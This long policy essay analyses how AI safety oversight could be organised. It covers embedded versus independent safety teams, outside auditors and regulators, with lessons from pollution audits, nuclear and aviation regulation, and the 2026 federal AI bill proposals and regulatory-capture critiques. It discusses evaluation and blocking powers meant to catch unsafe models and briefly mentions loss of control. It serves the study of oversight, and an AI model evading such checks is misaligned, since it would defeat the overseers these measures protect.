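Separation can also make safety work worse. Many faults arise during training, when researchers choose the data, write the practice tasks and decide what to reward. Anthropic found evidence that flawed practice tasks had contributed to recent incidents. A safety researcher working beside the people who write those tasks could spot a bad one the same day. A separate team that receives only the finished model might notice the odd behavior months later, without knowing the cause, when retraining would be expensive.

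Separating a safety team from the engineers also reduces its information and influence. Engineers tell close colleagues about small problems that they wouldn't put in a formal report. They are more likely to accept a correction from someone who understands their work than from a department they meet only before a launch. If a separate team has to work with older models or fewer chips, the best researchers may not want to join it.

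OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2024, when it said it would spread the Superalignment team's members across its other research groups. The reasoning was sound but incomplete, because a researcher who joins a product team usually gets a new manager, whose own success may depend on the launch date. After the move, nobody was specifically responsible for spending a fifth of the company's computing power on the long-term problem, and outsiders had no team whose progress they could follow.

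A company could keep most of the benefits of both arrangements by drawing on the three lines model, which separates checking work from doing it but leaves safety work in the operating teams. Safety researchers could sit with the people training an AI model, see the same data and fix faults as they arise. Their pay and promotion would depend on a head of safety who answers to the board. A smaller group that did not help build the model would then recommend whether to release it, since people who have spent months making a model safe are poor judges of whether they have succeeded.

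Such an arrangement would also need a rule that no launch can go ahead without the safety group's written approval. If launches went ahead unless someone objected, a group short of time or information would usually let them through. Requiring approval would give managers who want a launch a reason to supply the staff, chips and test results the group needs. It would also give them a reason to press for quick approval, so the board would have to see any disagreement in the reviewers' own words.

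## Would safety decisions be better made outside the company?

The people who control a company can remove its internal checks, and those checks bind only that company. In the game-theory model described earlier, the leader cannot be as cautious without risking its lead when a follower is willing to skimp on safety, so a strong safety board at the leading company achieves little if the company behind it has none. An outside body can hold both companies to the same standard.

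The first four bodies in the table run from weakest to strongest. The fifth would take over some of the safety work itself.

| Outside body | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What happens after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | The developer | The developer | The board hears about it and the company decides what to do |
| Licensed private assessor | The developer or a common industry fund | The developer from an approved list, or an agency by lot | An agency may act on the report, and a lax assessor can lose its licence |
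| Public testing body | Taxpayers | The government | The body gives advice, but the developer may still release the model |
| Regulator with blocking power | Taxpayers or industry fees | The government | The developer must fix the problem before training or release |
| Shared safety institution | All developers, the government or both | A board that no single developer controls | Its staff help to repair the model, and may withhold approval if the law lets them |

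The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord belong in the first row. Experience in other industries suggests how well such arrangements can work.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

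1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat about a fifth of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that matched the engineers' own.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but about 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful under the new one. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

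Changing who chooses and pays an auditor can therefore make the same people more honest. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, but the repeat measurements probably mattered, because if an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them.

AI assessors have no instrument that measures misalignment the way a probe measures smoke, so a second team could honestly disagree with the first. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, so truthful reports had consequences.

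### Bank analysts after 2003

In the 1990s, analysts at investment banks advised the public on the shares of companies whose business their banks wanted. Some publicly praised shares that they ridiculed in private emails. In April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with US regulators. They also had to give analysts separate managers, stop tying analysts' pay to investment-banking revenue and keep analysts out of sales pitches to clients.

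*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts were no longer more likely to recommend a company's shares if their bank had ties to it. But analysts with such ties were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias fell substantially at the banks in the settlement but persisted at other banks, which faced only the industry's new general rules.

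The reforms did more to stop undeserved praise than to encourage the reporting of bad news. AI assessors under similar rules might stop calling a risky model safe but still hesitate to call it dangerous. Requiring a numerical risk estimate, or a plain pass or fail, would make that hesitation easier to see.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1974, Congress gave these jobs to separate agencies. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began licensing and inspecting reactors in January 1975.

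In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the earlier agency's regulatory staff. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody clearly warned other plants, and the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

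Splitting an agency removes a conflict from its legal duties, but its staff may keep their old habits. The United States hasn't made even that split for AI. Its main AI testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, whose wider job is to help American industry grow.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported directly to it. Under a system adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

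Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in the design, and important FAA officials did not know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

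The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

A regulator that delegates its checks needs to choose the people who do them and keep enough experts to question their work. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees do its delegated checks. Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for AI regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would allow either a government agency or authorised private organisations to test AI models.

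### What developers must already do

California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, but only the EU law lets officials take a model off the market.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks and protect the models from theft |
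| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Outside assessment** | Optional | Optional | Expected under a voluntary code of practice, with exceptions |
| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

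For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the EU can recall only models on the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it for research in California.

According to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent verification of key disclosures. Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December.

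### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would rely at first on independent evaluators and give a government agency power to act on their findings. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the stricter principles that Amodei outlined in November.

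| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | The most capable models, with no figure given | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Frontier companies |
| **Who assesses** | CAISI before release, an annual auditor, and CAISI-certified assessors from time to time | At least one independent evaluator, perhaps replaced later by an agency | Agencies or organisations they license, plus embedded evaluators |
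| **After a bad result** | The developer publishes its response and may release the model | Fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on existing ones in extreme cases | The government can block release, training or internal use |
| **State laws on the same risks** | Congress overrides them | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Not among the five principles |

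Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards but have no power "to approve or block deployments". Khan (2026), in a critique that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this closer to an advisory body than a gate. Khan sees value in not giving one government office control over every release. But without that control, the plan relies on publicity and on liability for severe harm, and a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, hopes CAISI can help prevent harm "before it occurs", but it could do so only if developers took its advice.

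OpenAI's annual audits also have the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because the developer would hire the auditor. Anthropic's plan addresses this more directly. It suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, having agencies rate them, and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Suppose three assessors would fail a dangerous model with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%. A developer that knows this will hire the third. Assigning one of the three at random would raise the chance of a failing result from 30% to 60%.

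But Anthropic offers these measures mainly as options. Its basic requirement is that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, possibly one the developer chooses. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and could not have a financial interest in the developer.

Anthropic's plan would also operate mostly after a model is released, whereas an aircraft regulator approves a design before the aircraft carries passengers. The agency would review documents that developers publish when they release a model or at six-month intervals. It could act if an evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from models "as deployed".

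Amodei's November principles go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, so they would cover models that the company never sells. OpenAI would also have certified assessors examine highly capable internal models, but its mandatory CAISI test applies only before public release.

### Is CAISI ready?

Companies submit their models to CAISI for testing voluntarily. OpenAI favors making the tests compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise, which could take years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Twenty experts at $500,000 each would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

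CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and Congress was asking why. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some work continued, and in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

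In June, a House committee unanimously backed a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until lawmakers had a better idea of the cost. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that proposal too.

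Khan thinks that even with $100 million, CAISI would struggle to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and to set up secure computers for classified tests. It would also have to invent many of its tests, since there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with the developers. Khan warns that whoever defines the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, so CAISI, as the public body, should make the final choice and publish its methods.

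Government testing is more practical when there are few developers. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. They would also have better access to secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. The case for private assessors would be stronger if each company began submitting dozens of models a year.

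### When the deadline passes

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the legal deadline. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, or 30 a year, and CAISI has one team that needs three weeks per model. The team could finish 17 a year, and developers could release the other 13 without a completed test. A developer that expected a poor result would have a reason to submit its model when the team was busiest.

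American drug law once worked in a similar way. Under a 1938 act, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

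If developers must wait for approval, a government could stop all new models by leaving the regulator short of staff. Khan suggests a limited extension when a deadline passes. A law could also require a licensed private assessor, chosen by lot, to finish the test within a fixed time if the extension runs out. This would give developers some protection from endless delay, and no model would go on sale untested.

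Short deadlines can also make reviews worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need safety warnings or withdrawal later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Embedded evaluators could reduce the rush by letting an AI regulator start its tests during training.

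### Assessors who want to work for developers

Most people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or could earn much more by joining one. Khan thinks some movement of staff between developers and outside assessors is almost unavoidable.

Credit rating agencies provide evidence of the danger. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved, but not those of other companies. But the hope of a better job can also encourage good work. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts later hired by investment banks were on average more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities.

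The danger therefore comes mainly from assessing a likely future employer. A general ban on working in the industry would keep many good people out of public service. A narrower rule could bar assessors from joining any developer they had reviewed in the past year or two, and make them withdraw from a review once they began discussing a job with its developer. But there are only about five frontier developers, so even this rule could bar an experienced assessor from most of them. The government or the common fund might have to pay assessors during the waiting period.

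In its plan, Anthropic suggests waiting periods and disclosure of evaluators' shareholdings and past jobs. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan would bring industry experts into CAISI temporarily but does not propose such protections.

### A blocking power in political hands

A government that can block a model's release can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In February 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from selling to the government after a dispute over military uses of its models. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that some observers called this revenge. Officials with a general power to block releases could have threatened Anthropic's whole business.

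Officials could also clear a favoured company's dangerous model. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics feared that politicians might alter or soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Supporters said that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

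Secret standards make favouritism hard to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the August testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In his November principles, Amodei calls for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Anthropic's June plan lists three protections that lawmakers could combine:

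- The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty, with temporary measures available in an emergency.
- It could act only on the listed violations, and not on its own opinion of the risk.
- It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly.

The second protection would stop the agency from acting on a danger that its own experts had found but an evaluator had missed. A better rule might let the agency act on its own evidence as long as it published its reasons and a court reviewed them within days. A judge with security clearance would need to review any secret evidence about weapons.

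Formal independence helps, but a president can challenge it. By law, a president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without alleging any of these.

### One safety institution for every developer

The nuclear industry also has a shared safety institution. After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded and jointly funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its teams, which include experts from other plants, inspect reactors, grade them and share lessons from faults. The companies' joint insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules, so the improvement wasn't due to the institute alone.

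Power companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most served separate regions and did not compete for customers, and another accident anywhere might have turned the public against all of them. The NRC could also shut a plant that ignored advice. AI developers also have reason to worry about each other's accidents, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for everyone, but they compete far more directly than power companies did.

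A shared AI institution could start with work that every developer needs and none can easily sell:

- It could investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and warn every company about the cause.
- It could build tests and monitoring tools.
- It could use the chips that the AI Futures Project would let companies donate to outside safety research.

Such an institution would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because a company would no longer bear the whole cost of a safety tool that its rivals could copy. Companies would still have to do other work themselves, such as correcting flawed practice tasks during training. An institution that knew every developer's methods would also be a target for spies, and a mistake in its tests could affect every model. A second, smaller group of assessors would give some protection against such mistakes.

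### Which parts could come first?

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about whether this will lead to regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

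Congress could cancel state laws in a day, but building a capable federal testing body would take years. Khan warns that there might be no working rules in the meantime. A safer law would leave SB 53 and similar state laws in force until the federal body had shown that it could do its job.

Changing how companies choose and pay their assessors would be faster than creating a new agency. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a neutral party could assign assessors by lot. Qualified assessors are scarce, so the pool might be small at first, but developers could no longer pick the most lenient one. The assessors could also gain experience before a regulator began to act on their reports.

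## Do the leading companies' calls for restraint serve their own interests?

Anthropic and OpenAI have drafted much of the agenda for the laws that would govern them. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to protect themselves from competition. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. The US airline industry is a standard example. A new airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled services and granted none.

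Regulatory capture does not require insincerity, since a chief executive who truly fears AI may still propose a rule that keeps rivals out. A cynical executive may also propose a rule that protects everybody, so arguments about Amodei's motives settle little. It is more useful to ask what each company would lose under the rule it proposes, and whether it lobbies for what it publicly recommends.

### What the critics argue

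David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has said for over a year that calls for restraint serve the companies' own interests. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and testing under Amodei's November plan, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

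The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only 0.03% at Anthropic, whose revenue was recently running at about $68 billion a year. Axios also noted in July that the leading companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

Sacks's objection to the threshold of 10^25 computing operations is weaker. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the leading models. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Raising the threshold to that level would therefore exempt most of Anthropic's recent models.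 Anthropic's June framework also exempts developers whose AI revenue and research spending are both below set limits, however large their models are.

Those limits would cover more companies as the industry grew, so a law would need to update them. In October, Sacks conceded that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He and Amodei disagree less on that point than their public quarrel suggests.

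Sacks would rather have developers slow down voluntarily and rely on product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He fears that an approval agency would create long queues and give a few people too much power. He also has interests of his own, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy because he came to the White House from Silicon Valley investing, where many people gain from light rules.

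Dave Karpf's objection is almost the opposite, since he wants stronger government. He believes Amodei means what he writes. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf thinks the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt practices it already had. He expects the company to revise these proposals once they get in its way.

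Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to eventually apply to work there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

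Amodei's November plan partly addresses this. It would let the government block training, and he now writes that universal compliance requires a law. The plan does not solve the problem of pay. That would need something like the common fund in Anthropic's June framework.

The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*).

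The signers included the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should develop faster. Some signers would gain if Anthropic lost influence. Igor Babuschkin co-founded its rival xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models. Signers who want to stop AI and signers who want to speed it up agreed on the accusation, but the statement contains no alternative policy.

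It seems unfair to say that Anthropic "quietly" dropped its pause commitment, because it published the decision and its reasons. The charge that it is racing is harder to dismiss. Amodei argues that having a careful company at the front makes everyone safer, but this still requires Anthropic to stay ahead.

### What did Anthropic lobby for?

The best evidence on self-serving regulation is a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to act. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. It contained nothing on pacing, although Amodei had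 published an essay on the subject a month earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's draft "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". He argues that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also argues that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

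Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had copied the damage threshold from California law and that the pacing ideas were too new to write into a bill. He said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei had written that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

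Sacks thought this bill covered too many companies, and Mowshowitz thought it required too little of those it covered. Both could be right. The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public essays on points where a strong law would burden the company most, though this does not show that the essays are insincere. Cimino explained that policymakers had asked to see the framework in the form of a bill. Such requests are ordinary, but regulatory capture can begin with them, because a company's draft becomes the text that everyone else has to amend. Requiring companies to publish the bills they circulate would let critics respond earlier.

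OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed strict state laws on AI. On 30 November 2026, he and Altman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that they proposed no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, which suggests it was willing to give something up.

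### What would the proposals cost their authors?

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to slow the largest companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors" (quoted in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The waiting period fits that description best, because it most burdens companies whose models do much of their research, and Anthropic is among the most automated. Government power to block training would also mainly affect the leading companies. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, though that is his own account.

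A self-interested company can have reason to want a rule that also helps everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer would gain by lobbying for a binding rule that slows both, even though neither would gain by slowing alone.

DuPont faced a similar choice in the 1980s. It was the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits on the chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may have helped DuPont against smaller producers, but it also protected the ozone layer.

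The same reasoning applies to the remedies for the AI race, since each would help some companies more than others.

| Rule | Who gains | Who loses | How to reduce the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer stays at its present capability | The leader, because nobody can catch up | Followers and their customers | Set one ceiling for everyone |
| Costly testing before release | Companies with large revenues | Developers just above the threshold | Exempt small developers, or pay for tests from a common fund |
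| Restricted access to the strongest models | Approved partners, and developers that keep using the models internally | Excluded businesses and outside researchers | Publish the criteria and set an end date |
| Mandatory outside evaluators | Companies that already have them, and the assessors they hire | Developers with weak or secretive safety practices | Let a neutral body choose and pay the evaluators |

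How much a freeze would favor the leading company depends on its wording. If the law held every developer at its own present level, today's ranking would become permanent. If it set one ceiling at the leader's level, followers could keep improving until they reached it. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so the leader's advantage might disappear within a year. A leading company would therefore give up much more by supporting the single ceiling.

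Testing rules need not destroy competition either. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison favors AI regulation because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. The high cost of chips already keeps most companies out.

Amodei's choice of limits also suits his company. In September he suggested two methods: capping the computing power used for capability research, and blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh notes that it also avoids directly reducing demand for chips. Anthropic has promised to buy an enormous amount of computing power, so a cap could leave it paying for chips it could not use as it wished. The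 AI Futures Project, which has no such purchase commitments, sees the same advantage in limits based on risk but would also cap computing power.

### How much money depends on speed?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

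Even a short delay can therefore be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third. At that rate, it would reach about $25 billion in the next quarter, or about $21 billion if all of that growth came six weeks later. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November should cost much less, because Anthropic can still sell more of its existing models. According to EconoTimes, the investment firm Wedbush expected his plans to have little effect on revenue in the near term. Investors may be less willing to accept restraint if it starts to cost more.

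OpenAI has less room to slow down. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November, so it spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue. By the end of that month its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. With large losses and flat revenue, OpenAI needs investors to believe that its next model will bring in far more money.

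The pressure extends beyond the developers. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. If the AI-tied shares fell by 20% and all others held steady, the whole market would fall by 8%. Politicians who ordered a strict slowdown might have to answer to people whose pensions had shrunk.

### What may a public benefit corporation put first?

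Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board may delay a profitable model or spend heavily on safety without showing that this will increase profits later, but it cannot ignore shareholders' returns altogether.

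Courts accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, as long as some person of sound judgment would have made it. This protects a board that chooses safety, but also one that gives safety much less weight. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is less than a 700,000th of the company, so the threshold is low for an investor. A member of the public harmed by an AI system can bring other claims, but not this one.

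On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic relies more on its trust's power to choose directors.

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. The founders' special voting share prevents outside shareholders from simply voting them out. But a falling share price would hurt the company, because it pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to build data centres. Quarterly results will also make the cost of a slowdown more visible to investors.

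A listing has one advantage for safety, which is that securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. Executives who play down a serious danger therefore take a legal risk, though they may also write vaguer warnings to protect themselves. Being listed has not ruled out small sacrifices, since Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and 14-day waiting period eleven days after the sale, but a year's delay would be a much harder test.

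### What do voters and Congress want?

Surveys suggest that Americans would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, but its finding is consistent with Gallup's. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, and neither measured how much money or convenience people would give up.

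AI became a central issue in the November 2026 elections, but largely for other reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the backlash partly to data centres' strain on local resources and to fears about electricity bills and jobs. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Such rules could slow the industry by limiting its computing power, but voters worried about electricity bills do not necessarily support a waiting period for AI research.

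Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need some Republican support. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override a veto by President Trump. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

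Some supporters of regulation also want the companies to have less say in it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) says that Trump was a fool to think no regulation was needed, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compared the problem to a sport whose players also referee it (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). To follow that advice, legislators would need their own experts, and the government's AI testing centre is still small. States can act without waiting for Congress or the president. The next binding limits may well come from California, where SB 53 is already in force. In December, Senator Josh Becker introduced a separate bill there, SB 27, to cap the share of computing power that goes into frontier research.
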